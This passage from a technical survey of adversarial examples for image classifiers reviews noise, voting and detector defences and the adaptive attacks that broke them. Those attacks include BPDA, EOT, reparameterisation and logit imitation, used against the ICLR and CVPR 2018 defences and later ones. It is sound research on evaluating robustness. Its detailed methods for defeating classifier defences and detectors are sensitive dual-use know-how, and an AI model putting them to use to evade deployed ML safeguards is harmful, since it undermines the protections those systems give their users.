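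Deep networks easily exceed this limit. Cao and Gong (2017), in *Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification*, took a handwritten 0 and used three versions of the Carlini-Wagner attack to make a network classify it as each of the other nine digits. They then classified 10,000 random points around each adversarial image. For most of these images, the majority of the points were classified as 0. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, describe the shape behind this as an "adversarial cone", in which the adversarial image lies in a narrow wedge of the wrong class and the true class surrounds it on most sides. A random step from such a point usually leads back to the true class, whereas in the linear model it does so less than half the time.

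Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020), in *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, found further signs of this instability in the second derivatives of the network's output with respect to the pixels, which measure how sharply the output curves around an image. The largest values were on average about ten times higher at adversarial images than at the originals. They suspect that the search for a nearby adversarial image produces this sensitivity, because the search favours places where the output changes quickly.

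Curvature therefore helps the defender against an attacker who stops at the boundary. The formula correctly predicts the direction of the effect beyond the boundary, but its exact percentages don't apply to deep networks.

### The recovery window

Dziedzic and Krishnan measured how much a defender can gain from this fragility. They attacked CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks with PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack, tuned to keep the adversarial images close to the originals, and reduced accuracy to zero. They then disturbed the adversarial images in five ways before classifying them again: Gaussian noise, uniform noise, reduced colour depth, compression that removes high frequencies (fine detail), and compression by singular value decomposition (SVD), which keeps only the strongest patterns in an image.

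At its best strength, each disturbance brought accuracy back to about 85% on CIFAR-10 and 70% on ImageNet. The same networks scored 93.6% and 76.1% on clean images, so the defences recovered most of the accuracy lost to the attacks. The five accuracy curves peaked at about the same L2 size of disturbance, so the size of the disturbance mattered more than its type.

Taking a vote over several noisy copies of an attacked image also improves accuracy, though it could never do so in the linear model. Dziedzic and Krishnan classified each attacked CIFAR-10 image 128 times, adding fresh uniform noise each time, and took the most frequent label. At the best noise level, accuracy came within three percentage points of the undefended network's accuracy on clean images.

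All of these attackers ignored the defence and stopped near the decision boundary. To test attacks that go further past it, Dziedzic and Krishnan ran increasingly strong Carlini-Wagner attacks on one ImageNet image. They added Gaussian noise to each adversarial image at many levels and classified it 100 times per level. The network still predicted the attacker's label when there was little noise, the true label when there was more, and an unrelated class when there was too much. They call the range of noise levels that restores the true label the recovery window.

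When an adversarial image was very close to the original, a wide range of noise levels restored the correct label. That range narrowed as the attack moved the image further away, until no noise level worked, although the change was reportedly still invisible to the eye. The linear model has only two classes, so noise can't push an image into an unrelated one, but there too, undoing the attack eventually requires more noise than a picture can tolerate.

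A defender can add only so much noise before accuracy on clean images suffers. With uniform noise of up to 0.03 per pixel value, the CIFAR-10 network classified 92.6% of clean images correctly. Accuracy fell to 85.2% at 0.07 and 70.7% at 0.1. A defender who keeps adding noise to counter stronger attacks soon loses more accuracy on clean images than an attacker would take away.

### One attack for several disturbances

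Because the disturbances behave so similarly, an attacker may not need to know which one the defender uses. Dziedzic and Krishnan tested this by designing a Carlini-Wagner attack against one disturbance and trying the resulting images on the others. They also included Laplace noise, which produces large values more often than Gaussian noise. The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 images classified correctly in some of their tests.

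| Attack designed against | Frequency compression | Colour-depth reduction | SVD compression | Gaussian noise | Uniform noise | Laplace noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 93 | 93 | 93 | 93 | 92 | 91 |
| Frequency compression | 0 | 81 | 83 | 81 | 80 | 79 |
| SVD compression | 2 | 48 | 1 | 47 | 63 | 66 |
| Gaussian noise | 4 | 49 | 45 | 52 | 62 | 60 |
| Laplace noise | 3 | 23 | 25 | 24 | 39 | 47 |

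The attack on frequency compression defeats that defence completely but hardly affects the other five. Images designed to survive Laplace noise do the most damage to every defence except the two kinds of compression for which the table includes a dedicated attack. This is probably because the attacks push images different distances past the classifier's decision boundary. Frequency compression always changes an image in the same way, so the attacker only has to cross the boundary of one fixed classifier and may stop just beyond it. An image that has to keep its wrong label under strong random noise must lie further from the boundary, where other disturbances can't easily change its label either. Dziedzic and Krishnan similarly attribute the better transfer of attacks on uniform noise, compared with Gaussian noise, to the higher noise level they used.

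On ImageNet, accuracy on the Laplace images was 4% with SVD compression and 30% with Gaussian noise. These attacks were fairly weak because the attacker could adapt to the noise only once. Without that limit, Dziedzic and Krishnan reduced the noise defence's accuracy to zero. The attacks had no fixed perturbation budget, however, so the percentages give little indication of robust accuracy at a particular ε.

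### Voting over a region

Cao and Gong based a defence on their observation about the handwritten 0. Their region-based classifier draws 1,000 random points from a cube around the image, classifies each with an ordinary network and returns the most common label. They made the cube as large as they could without losing accuracy on clean validation images, which let each pixel value vary by up to 0.3 on MNIST and 0.02 on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on clean test images was unchanged, at 99.4% on MNIST and 90.1% on CIFAR-10.

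The defence cut the success rate of the targeted L2 Carlini-Wagner attack with κ = 0 from 100% to 0.2% on MNIST and 2.6% on CIFAR-10. Untargeted attacks succeeded more often, at 19% and 16% respectively, because the attacker could try all nine wrong labels and needed only one to survive the vote.

The other attacks they tried show how misleading a minimum-distance test can be here. These are the targeted L-infinity attacks on CIFAR-10, all computed on the ordinary network:

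| Attack | Average L-infinity change | Success against the ordinary network | Success against the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.024 | 72% | 50% |
| Iterated FGSM | 0.008 | 100% | 29% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.007 | 100% | 2.7% |

FGSM is the worst of the three attacks by the usual standard, because it fails more often and changes the image about three times as much. It is still the most effective against the vote, because its coarse steps overshoot the decision boundary. A designer who chose the Carlini-Wagner attack for its reputation and left κ at zero would be using the attack that makes this defence look strongest.

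Raising κ, the attack's confidence parameter, removes the protection. The targeted Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded against the vote every time on MNIST once κ reached about 20, and every time on CIFAR-10 at a higher κ. The attacker didn't need the vote's gradient or any other knowledge of the defence, because the adversarial images were still generated using only the ordinary network.

Cao and Gong also tried a simpler way to push a finished adversarial image further past the decision boundary, by extending the change in the same direction. Even when they doubled the change, this succeeded at most 64% of the time on MNIST. Aiming for a large margin from the start did better with a smaller change, presumably because the best direction for reaching the boundary differs from the best direction for getting well past it.

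### A detector that looks at neighbours

High confidence also weakens some defences that don't try to restore the label. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, tested a detector that compares an image's internal features with those of its nearest neighbours. If rᵢ is the distance to the i-th nearest of k neighbours, the local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) is estimated as:

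LID = −( (1/k) Σᵢ log(rᵢ/rₖ) )⁻¹

The estimate is small when the neighbours' distances are spread out and large when they are nearly equal. Three neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 4 give about 1.4, while distances of 3.6, 3.8 and 4 give about 19. The detector computes this value at each layer of the network and learns which patterns are typical of adversarial images. Its designers had proposed LID for studying adversarial images rather than as a defence, but in their tests it separated adversarial images from ordinary ones well. The Carlini-Wagner images in those tests all had κ = 0.

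Athalye and colleagues had already shown that high-confidence images get past the detector. Lu and colleagues tested whether training it on such images would help. They trained a separate detector for each value of κ and tested it on the same attack at the same κ, which gave it knowledge that a real defender would not have. The table shows the share of Carlini-Wagner images each detector caught.

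| κ | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89% | 59% |
| 10 | 65% | 54% |
| 20 | 43% | 37% |
| 30 | 43% | 31% |
| 40 | 40% | 49% |

On CIFAR-10, most of the drop in detection comes between κ = 0 and κ = 20. On MNIST, detection partly recovers at κ = 40, so a tester who tried only the highest value would have missed the detector's worst result. Training one detector on all five values of κ together made detection worse, with the rate on CIFAR-10 images at κ = 0 falling from 89% to 45%.

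The detector measures distances between features, not the stability of a label, so the noise formula doesn't directly explain these results. Confidence also isn't the only factor that affects detection, since EAD images with κ = 0, chosen for the smallest combined L1 and L2 penalty, escaped the CIFAR-10 detector 57% of the time.

### What high confidence costs

A larger margin usually requires a larger change to the image. In the tests of region-based classification, the κ that gave 100% success increased the average L2 change by 70% on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10. Some MNIST digits became hard to read. Cao and Gong cite a 2 altered to be classified as a 9 and a 4 altered to be classified as a 0, and argue that such images shouldn't count as successes because a person might no longer give them their original label. The attack's true success rate is therefore below 100%, though they did not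 measure by how much.

But using a single κ for all images overstates how much more an attacker must change each image to beat the defence. When Cao and Gong tried several values of κ for each image and kept the smallest change that worked, the targeted attack still always succeeded, and the average L2 change rose only from 2.01 to 2.65 on MNIST and from 0.18 to 0.26 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 average is well within the common L2 budget of 0.5. The defence does force the attacker to change the image more, but this gain is far smaller than a fall in attack success from 100% to 2.6% suggests.

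A defender can also adjust the disturbance to the network's confidence in each image. Samavatian, Majumdar and colleagues (2022), in *DNNShield*, found that earlier defences based on approximate hardware restored fewer than 20% of labels at high confidence. They then tested a defence that injects errors of a fixed size into a network and flags an image if its label changes. With small errors, it missed most adversarial images. With errors large enough to catch them, it also flagged 80% of the clean images, roughly as the linear model predicts. Their own defence disturbs the network more when the network is more confident, and they report that it detects 86% to 88% of adversarial images.

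This adjustment could not work in the linear model. If s is always half the margin, every image, clean or adversarial, flips with a probability of 2.3%. A defence of this kind works only if adversarial images are less stable than clean images of equal confidence. This is often true of deep networks, but an attacker who targets the difference may be able to remove it.

### The Odds are Odd

Roth and colleagues built a detector on exactly this difference. They add noise to an image many times and measure how far the logits shift, on average, from the predicted class towards each of the others. If the network labels an image y and i is another class, the shift is:

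shift = average of [ zᵢ(x+η) − z_y(x+η) ] − [ zᵢ(x) − z_y(x) ]

where x is the image, η is the noise and z gives the logits. The test compares the shift with its usual size on ordinary images and flags the image if it exceeds a threshold for any class i. That class is then the test's guess at the true label. In a network with linear logits, noise that averages to zero would give an average shift of zero for every image, so the test depends entirely on the curvature of deep networks.

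On CIFAR-10, Roth and colleagues detected 99% of adversarial images made by PGD with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of clean images. With the guessed labels, the system classified 96% of clean and 92% of adversarial images correctly. Detection hardly changed between 10 and 1,000 PGD steps, so the high detection rate was not caused by stopping the attack too early.

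High confidence alone doesn't defeat this test. In *Are Odds Really Odd?*, Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019) attacked a CIFAR-10 network with the same budget and κ = 50, and the test still caught over 96% of the images at all but the lowest of four noise levels. The true class also became the most likely label again over a range of noise levels. A large margin in a deep network therefore doesn't guarantee stability under noise, contrary to what the linear formula implies.

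Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, explain the failure by splitting the shift into two parts: the other class's lead after noise is added, and the predicted class's lead before it. The table illustrates this with invented numbers for four images that a network labels dog, with cat as the other class.

| Image | Dog's lead before noise | Cat's average lead after noise | Shift towards cat |
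|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photograph of a dog | 7 | −6 | 1 |
| Cat, minimum-distance attack | 0.1 | 3 | 3.1 |
| Cat, high-confidence attack | 20 | −8 | 12 |
| Cat, attack that imitates the ordinary photograph | 7 | −6 | 1 |

The minimum-distance image is detectable because noise restores the true class. The high-confidence image keeps its wrong label under noise, but that label's lead was so implausibly large that losing even part of it stands out. Roth and colleagues had tried an attack that uses EOT to average PGD's loss over noisy copies of the image. Tramèr and colleagues point out that this makes the image more stable but does not stop its confidence from growing abnormally large. Against a deep network, the attacker has to match the confidence and stability of clean images separately, whereas in logistic regression, a linear model, both follow from the distance to the boundary, so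 matching one would match the other.

Tramèr and colleagues therefore picked an ordinary image from another class and used PGD to make the adversarial image's logits as close as possible to that image's, instead of maximising the margin. The resulting images always fooled the classifier, and the test caught only 17% of them. A version of the test that used ten kinds of noise and took more computation caught 10%. When they also averaged the new objective over noisy copies, detection fell to zero.

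Hosseini and colleagues had independently found a very similar attack. They calculated the average logits of ordinary images in each class, with and without noise, and made the adversarial image's logits resemble both averages. They also strengthened the defence by training a small neural network to detect adversarial images from the clean and noisy logits. The table gives detection rates at one of the noise levels, with thresholds that wrongly flag 5% of ordinary images.

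| Attack, L-infinity budget 8/255 | Test of Roth and colleagues | Trained detector |
|---|---|---|
| κ = 50 | 99.9% | 100% |
| κ = 50, averaged over noisy copies | 48.8% | 93.5% |
| Imitating ordinary logits | 2.2% | 1.6% |

In the last row, both detectors flag adversarial images less often than ordinary ones. All three attacks had the same perturbation budget, so the third gained its advantage from a better objective.

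Hosseini and colleagues then trained the detector on the imitating images themselves, and it caught 62.7% of them. When an attacker added the new detector's output to the loss, it caught only 1.7%. They then attacked the detector and retrained it on the results for 25 rounds, after which it caught 83.1% of the original imitations but only 2.9% of images from a fresh attack. They conclude that the statistics of logits cannot reveal adversarial images at all, which is a strong claim to base on one ordinary network and one dataset. Tramèr and colleagues note that it is hard to make an image imitate the logits of another class in adversarially trained networks, so their attack would probably fail if a defender combined the test with such a network. They leave open whether another attack would work.

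## Why can an attack fail when the classifier is not robust?

An attack can fail because its objective is poorly chosen. Attackers broke the statistical test of Roth and colleagues with ordinary gradient descent once they chose a better objective. An attack can also fail because the defence leaves it without a usable gradient, so the classifier looks robust although adversarial images still exist within the perturbation budget. This is called gradient masking, and it is the weakness of defensive distillation.

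In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner distinguish gradient masking that a network learns during training from gradient masking that a defence's design makes inevitable. They call the gradients in the second case obfuscated. Obfuscated gradients can be shattered, stochastic, or vanishing and exploding, and an attacker can overcome each type with a different technique.

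### Shattered gradients and BPDA

A shattered gradient is missing or wrong. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest 0.1 before classification. Both 0.530 and 0.531 become 0.5, so a tiny change has no effect on the output and the gradient is zero. PGD then leaves the image unchanged. But an attacker with a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, can raise 0.53 to just over 0.55, which rounds to 0.6. The rounding turns a change of just over 0.02 into a change of 0.1.

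Athalye and colleagues get around this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker first runs the image forward through the real defence, rounding included. When computing the gradient backwards, the attacker replaces the rounding with a smooth function that resembles it. Many defences process the image with a function g whose output stays close to its input, so the simplest stand-in is a function that changes nothing and has a slope of 1. With f for the classifier, this gives:

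∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at the processed image g(x)

For example, a linear classifier might compute the total −4a + 2b + 5c from three pixels a, b and c. It labels the image dog if the total is positive and cat if it is negative. The BPDA gradient is (−4, 2, 5), so an attacker who wants the label cat raises a and lowers b and c, in steps of 0.012.

| Step | Pixel values | After rounding | Total | Label |
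|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.530, 0.400, 0.270 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.3 | Dog |
| 1 | 0.542, 0.388, 0.258 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.3 | Dog |
| 2 | 0.554, 0.376, 0.246 | 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 | −0.6 | Cat |

According to the BPDA gradient, each step should lower the total by 0.132, but the first step leaves it unchanged and the second lowers it by 0.9. The approximation is poor for any single step, but it gives the right direction. Athalye and colleagues note that BPDA often needs more steps than ordinary gradient descent because of this inaccuracy.

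The forward pass has to stay exact. An attacker who left out the rounding would calculate a total of 0.03 for the original image and −0.10 after one step. They might stop there, even though the real classifier still labels the image dog. When Athalye and colleagues used the smooth stand-in in both the forward and backward passes, the attack failed completely against PixelDefend and was many times less effective against thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros.

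BPDA works only if a good stand-in exists. Tramèr and colleagues warn that the function must already be almost differentiable. An unnecessary stand-in can also weaken an attack. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, found this problem in the evaluation of Sabre, a defence that processes images before classification. Its designers had used BPDA although the processing was already differentiable, which discarded a useful gradient, and they reported an attack success rate of 11% on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. Carlini removed the stand-in by changing one line of code, and accuracy fell to 0%.

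The designers responded by adding a rounding step, with a formula meant to make it differentiable. Between jumps, however, the formula's output fell slightly as the pixel value rose. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so even a tiny slope in the wrong direction sends it away from the adversarial images. BPDA was appropriate this time, and the attack using it succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image, though Carlini had trained the network himself using the designers' code.

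A defence can also mask gradients without rounding or a similar operation. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) reports strong masking in fully differentiable networks, so showing that a defence is differentiable doesn't rule out masking.

### Stochastic gradients and EOT

Some defences draw random numbers each time they classify an image. Stochastic activation pruning, for example, sets randomly chosen neurons in each layer to zero. Every run therefore uses a slightly different network with its own gradient. An attacker who follows the gradient from one run is attacking a network that the defence will probably never use again.

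Suppose the gradient for one pixel is +3 in half of the draws and −2 in the other half. The average is +0.5, so raising the pixel helps the attacker overall, but a single draw points the wrong way half the time. The average of 100 draws points the wrong way only about 2% of the time. Expectation over transformation (EOT) uses this average. If r stands for the random draw and f_r for the resulting network, then:

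∇ₓ E[f_r(x)] = E[∇ₓ f_r(x)] ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ ∇ₓ f_rᵢ(x)

The attacker draws n random settings, computes a gradient for each and follows the average. Each step then takes n times as much computation. PGD with 100 steps and 100 draws per step needs 10,000 gradient computations for every image and every restart. Fewer draws are sometimes enough, and Athalye and colleagues used ten against stochastic activation pruning.

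The designers of a defence that randomly resizes and pads images had dismissed an attack over many more random settings as "computationally impossible", but expectation over transformation (EOT) reduced the defence's accuracy to zero. Athalye and colleagues also object to counting an attacker's computing time as protection. Taking ten seconds to attack instead of one does not make a defence more robust.

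An attack on a randomised defence is weaker if the attacker averages the finished results instead of averaging over the randomness at every step. Mixup Inference, for example, blends each image with other randomly chosen images and averages the logits. Its designers attacked each image several times and averaged the resulting adversarial images, which left accuracy at roughly 57%. Tramèr and colleagues point out that averaging several ineffective attacks is unlikely to produce an effective one. When they included the blending in each PGD step instead, accuracy fell to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% that the underlying network scored without the defence.

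### Vanishing or exploding gradients and reparameterisation

Some defences run a network many times, feeding each output back in as the next input. The gradient through all the passes is a product with one factor for each pass. If every pass halves the gradient, 100 passes shrink it by a factor of about 10³⁰, and if every pass doubles it, it grows by the same factor. After 200 passes, a computer using 32-bit numbers would store the results as zero and infinity.

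Defense-GAN uses a generator, a network that turns a list of random numbers z into a realistic handwritten digit. To classify an image, the defence runs a gradient descent loop that searches for the z whose digit most resembles the image, then classifies that digit. An attacker who differentiates through the whole loop gets a poor gradient.

Reparameterisation avoids the search. The attacker writes the altered image as x′ = h(z), choosing h so that the defence leaves its outputs unchanged, or g(h(z)) = h(z). For Defense-GAN, h is the generator itself, since the closest digit to a generated digit should be that same digit. The attacker then solves:

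minimise over z: ‖G(z) − x‖₂² + c · ℓ(G(z))

The loss ℓ falls as the classifier favours a wrong class, and c sets the weight of ℓ relative to distance, as in the Carlini-Wagner attack. The gradient passes through the generator only once, so it neither vanishes nor explodes. Athalye and colleagues succeeded on every image this way, with about 1.5 times the distortion needed to fool an undefended classifier.

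The images found by reparameterisation would fool Defense-GAN if it searched perfectly, but its search often ends at a slightly different image of a digit, which undoes the attack. Athalye and colleagues had to use BPDA instead, which left 55% accuracy. They also used BPDA against PixelDefend, the other looping defence in their study. Reparameterisation therefore exposed the flaw in the principle of Defense-GAN but did not break either defence in practice.

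### The defences of ICLR 2018

Athalye and colleagues developed these remedies for a study of nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. They examined every defence whose designers claimed white-box robustness, except two with mathematical proofs, and added the local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) detector. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients. The budgets below are L-infinity distances unless marked otherwise, and the masking defences are shown without added adversarial training.

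| Defence | Form of masking | Dataset and budget | Accuracy in designers' tests | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 50% | 0% |
| Input transformations, such as rebuilding the image from clean patches | Shattered, some also stochastic | ImageNet, small L2 budget | Over 60% | 0% |
| LID detector | Shattered | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | None claimed | 5% |
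| Stochastic activation pruning | Stochastic | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | Single-step attacks only | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | ImageNet, 0.031 | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing or exploding | MNIST, small L2 budget | 70% to over 95% | 55% |
| Adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 46% | 47% |
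| Cascade adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10, 0.015 | 16% | 15% |

Athalye and colleagues count six defences as completely broken and Defense-GAN as partly broken. PixelDefend's remaining 9% accuracy is no better than guessing among ten classes. They also tested the randomised defences under a stricter standard, counting an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong in all ten runs. Random resizing still had 0% accuracy, and stochastic activation pruning had less than 10%.

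Both defences that held up were forms of adversarial training. The cascade version trains a second network on adversarial images made for a first one. It held up partly because its designers had claimed little robustness. They had already run a strong attack and reported 16% accuracy at about half the usual perturbation budget, where ordinary adversarial training keeps over 70%.

### Two defences from CVPR 2018

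In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, Athalye and Carlini (2018) reduced two white-box defences accepted that year at the computer-vision conference CVPR to 0% accuracy on ImageNet. Their perturbation budget of 4/255 was smaller than those in the original papers.

Pixel Deflection replaces randomly chosen pixels with nearby ones and then removes the resulting noise. Since the replacement isn't differentiable, Athalye and Carlini attacked the defence with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). Their targeted attack made the classifier return the label they chose in at least nine of ten runs for 97% of images.

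The guided denoiser, which Uesato and colleagues also broke, is a network trained to remove adversarial changes. Running plain PGD through both the denoiser and the classifier was again enough to break it, and every targeted attack succeeded. Its designers had claimed security only against attackers who didn't know about the denoiser.

Athalye and Carlini consider security against oblivious attackers, who are unaware of the defence, to be of no practical use, because a serious attacker would expect that there might be one. Many earlier defences had already achieved this kind of security. They argue that even in a black-box setting, the attacker may know that a defence is in place and lack only its exact parameters.

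### Thirteen defences with adaptive attacks

After these results, designers began to attack their own defences. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of defence papers with adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They selected thirteen defences from three leading conferences to cover a variety of ideas, and broke every one, mostly with known techniques. Twelve of the thirteen teams replied and confirmed the results.

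A few of the thirteen papers still had no adaptive attack. In the others, the designers often reused an attack that had defeated an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Some attacks combined too many aims. For example, one detector flags an image if noise changes its label or if changing it takes too many gradient steps. Its designers attacked it with a four-term loss that was very hard to optimise. Tramèr and colleagues instead made a high-confidence adversarial image and moved it back towards the original until it passed both checks. This reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%, and the detector flagged none of the images.

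Other designers stopped their attacks too early. Ensemble Diversity trains several networks to disagree about the less likely classes, and it had no obvious gradient masking. Its designers used ten PGD steps and reported 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 0.01. Tripling the step size reduced accuracy to 26%, increasing the number of steps to 250 reduced it to 10%, and three restarts reduced it to 7%. A different kind of attack, which starts from a heavily altered image and works back towards the original, reduced it to zero.

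**k-Winners-Take-All** is designed to mask gradients. In each layer, it keeps only the k largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which outputs survive, so the logits jump. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, the original paper reported 13.1% accuracy with ordinary training and 50.0% with adversarial training. Its attacks used 20 to 40 steps without restarts, and its strongest black-box test used transfer attacks.

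When Tramèr and colleagues ran PGD for 400 steps, the loss fluctuated wildly and the attack seemed to find adversarial images only by chance. They plotted the loss along a random direction and found flat stretches separated by sudden jumps, all within a change of 0.1% to the image. The gradient was correct on each stretch but gave no information about the next jump.

The attack therefore averaged the slope of the loss over 20,000 random points around the image before each of 100 steps. This resembles EOT, except that the attacker supplies the randomness and the defence has none. Accuracy fell to 0% for the ordinary network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. Adversarial training alone keeps accuracy over 40% at this budget, so adding the defence removed nearly all the benefit of that training, probably because the attack used in training could not find the worst images either.

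Tramèr and colleagues expected asymmetrical adversarial training to withstand attack. This defence gives each class a detector, adversarially trained to reject altered images of the other classes. In one version, an ordinary classifier picks a label and the detector for that label accepts or rejects the image. The detectors are standard networks with usable gradients, and the designers had written an adaptive attack for the whole system.

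One attack first changed the classifier's label and then raised the highest score among the detectors for all the wrong classes. But the system rejects an image if the detector for the predicted label scores below the threshold, whatever the other detectors score. Suppose the classifier labels a dog as a cat, the threshold is 0, and the cat and fox detectors give scores of −1 and 2. Raising the fox score from 2 to 5 improves the attacker's loss, but the system still rejects the image because the cat score is still −1.

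Tramèr and colleagues picked one wrong class at a time, pushed the classifier slightly past the boundary into that class, and then raised only that class's detector score. They repeated this for every wrong class and kept the best result. With thresholds that wrongly rejected 5% of ordinary images, robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11%. In a second version, where the highest detector score determines the label, it fell from 55% to 37%. Doubling the steps to 200 and using ten restarts lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point, so they think much further reduction is unlikely.

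The designers' attack here used a loss that could improve without bringing the attacker any closer to success. Better gradients would not have fixed this, and even a perfect optimiser could have failed.

### Warning signs and what they miss

Athalye and colleagues list results that should not occur if an attack works properly. In one version of the study, they report that every masking defence they knew of showed at least one of these signs, but this covers only defences whose masking someone had already discovered. The signs also concern the gradients rather than the choice of loss, so a tester could easily have missed the problem with asymmetrical adversarial training.

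**A single-step attack beats an iterative one.** PGD should do better than FGSM, and if it does worse, it has probably got stuck. Carlini found this sign in the original Sabre paper, where accuracy was higher after 100 PGD steps than after a single FGSM step. On a speech dataset, 20 PGD steps raised accuracy from 83.57% to 95.68%. But the sign may be absent when both attacks fail. If rounding makes the gradient exactly zero, neither FGSM nor PGD changes the image. PGD can also beat FGSM while still being far from converged, as with Ensemble Diversity.

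**If a black-box attack beats a white-box one, that is a sign the white-box attack is failing**, because knowing more should never hurt an attacker. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training kept 80% accuracy under its designers' white-box attack but 67% under a transfer attack. This test depends on having a good black-box attack. Tramèr and colleagues warn that even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time, so they can seldom disprove a claim of 50% accuracy or less. Attacks that query the model avoid this problem, but they do poorly against randomised defences.

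Researchers still rely on this sign. *Fluently Lying* (2026) tested an object detector built on a spiking network, whose units communicate in pulses. White-box attacks had a strong effect and transferred images had almost none, which the study cites as evidence against gradient masking. The effect also grew steadily with more attack steps, which is better evidence because a failed transfer may only mean that the two models differ. The study leaves query-based attacks and the full AutoAttack suite to future work.

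**An unbounded attack fails.** An attacker with no limit on the change can replace the image entirely, so success should reach 100%. The Defense-GAN paper reports an unbounded attack that fooled its most vulnerable model only 30% of the time. A very large budget provides a similar test. One of the thirteen defences, based on error-correcting codes, kept nearly 40% accuracy at an L-infinity budget of 0.5, which is enough to turn any image grey. The paper proposing it cited the steep fall in accuracy before that point as evidence against gradient masking. Tramèr and colleagues found that the code applied several logarithms and exponentials in a row, which made the gradients numerically unstable. They bypassed some of these functions and used the Carlini-Wagner margin loss with several targets and restarts. This reduced accuracy at a budget of 0.031 from the reported 57% to below 5%.

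Undefended classifiers can also show signs of gradient masking. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) attacked undefended networks that read marks on ballots, and for one of them a larger budget did not always make the attack more successful. The study attributes the masking to rounding errors in networks that classify with almost complete confidence.

An attack's success at a large perturbation budget is weaker evidence that the attack works than its failure there is that the attack is flawed. *Keep It Real* (2025), a study of defences that compress images, argues that if attacks consistently fool a model at larger budgets, its robustness at smaller ones is more likely to be genuine. This reasoning can go wrong, as it did with Ensemble Everything Everywhere, a defence that classifies noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and combines the results from several layers of the network.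 Unbounded attacks on it turned a blank image into something recognisably like the target class, which suggested that its gradients were sound.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) found severe gradient masking within the usual perturbation budget of 8/255. They tested 100 images each from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, strengthening the attack one change at a time.

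| Attack | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on a copy that combines layers by a simple average, transferred to the defence | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same with EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same with further changes, including up to 100 draws per step and a margin loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The third row shows a transfer attack clearly beating a direct one, a sign the tester would have seen only by choosing the right copy to attack. Zhang and colleagues also used a test by Zimmermann and others that checks the attack itself. The tester retrains the last layer so that every image certainly has an adversarial image nearby, then runs the attack. The original attack on this defence found only 60% of these adversarial images. Attackers make mistakes too, and an error in the first version of the study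 allowed changes ten times larger than the budget.

If trying 100,000 random points within the perturbation budget finds adversarial images that PGD missed, PGD isn't working properly. Randomised defences can produce the same result for another reason. Tramèr and colleagues brought one MNIST classifier below 50% accuracy with a few thousand random changes, then found that it also mislabelled unaltered digits 5% to 10% of the time, so submitting the same digit often enough would eventually produce a wrong label.

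Designers can also inspect the gradients directly. *DRIFT* (2025) proposes a randomised defence and compares its gradients with the measured change in loss when the image moves slightly in a random direction. The two agreed closely, and the paper concludes that the defence does not mask its gradients. But the largest move had an L2 length of 0.01, far smaller than the usual attack budgets. The gradients of k-Winners-Take-All were also correct over short enough distances, and PGD still could not use them.

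## Does reducing an image's colour depth help?

Colour-depth reduction, also called input quantisation, rounds an image's pixel values before passing it to an ordinary network, which takes very little computation. Rounding leaves an attacker without a gradient, but Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) supplies a usable substitute. Rounding could still help by removing the small changes that make an image adversarial.

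### How rounding erases or enlarges a change

The usual 256 values of a colour channel take up 8 bits. To reduce this to b bits, the defender keeps 2ᵇ evenly spaced levels and moves each value x, on a scale from 0 to 1, to the nearest one:

T(x) = round( (2ᵇ − 1) · x ) / (2ᵇ − 1)

Neighbouring levels are 1/(2ᵇ − 1) apart, and rounding moves a value by at most half that distance. The table gives both distances on the scale from 0 to 255. The last column shows how many values an attacker with a budget of 8 can push to a different level, assuming the image's values are spread evenly over the range.

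| Bits | Levels | Distance between levels | Largest change from rounding | Values the attacker can push to another level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 255 | 127.5 | 6% |
| 2 | 4 | 85 | 42.5 | 19% |
| 3 | 8 | 36.4 | 18.2 | 44% |
| 4 | 16 | 17 | 8.5 | 94% |
| 5 | 32 | 8.2 | 4.1 | 100% |

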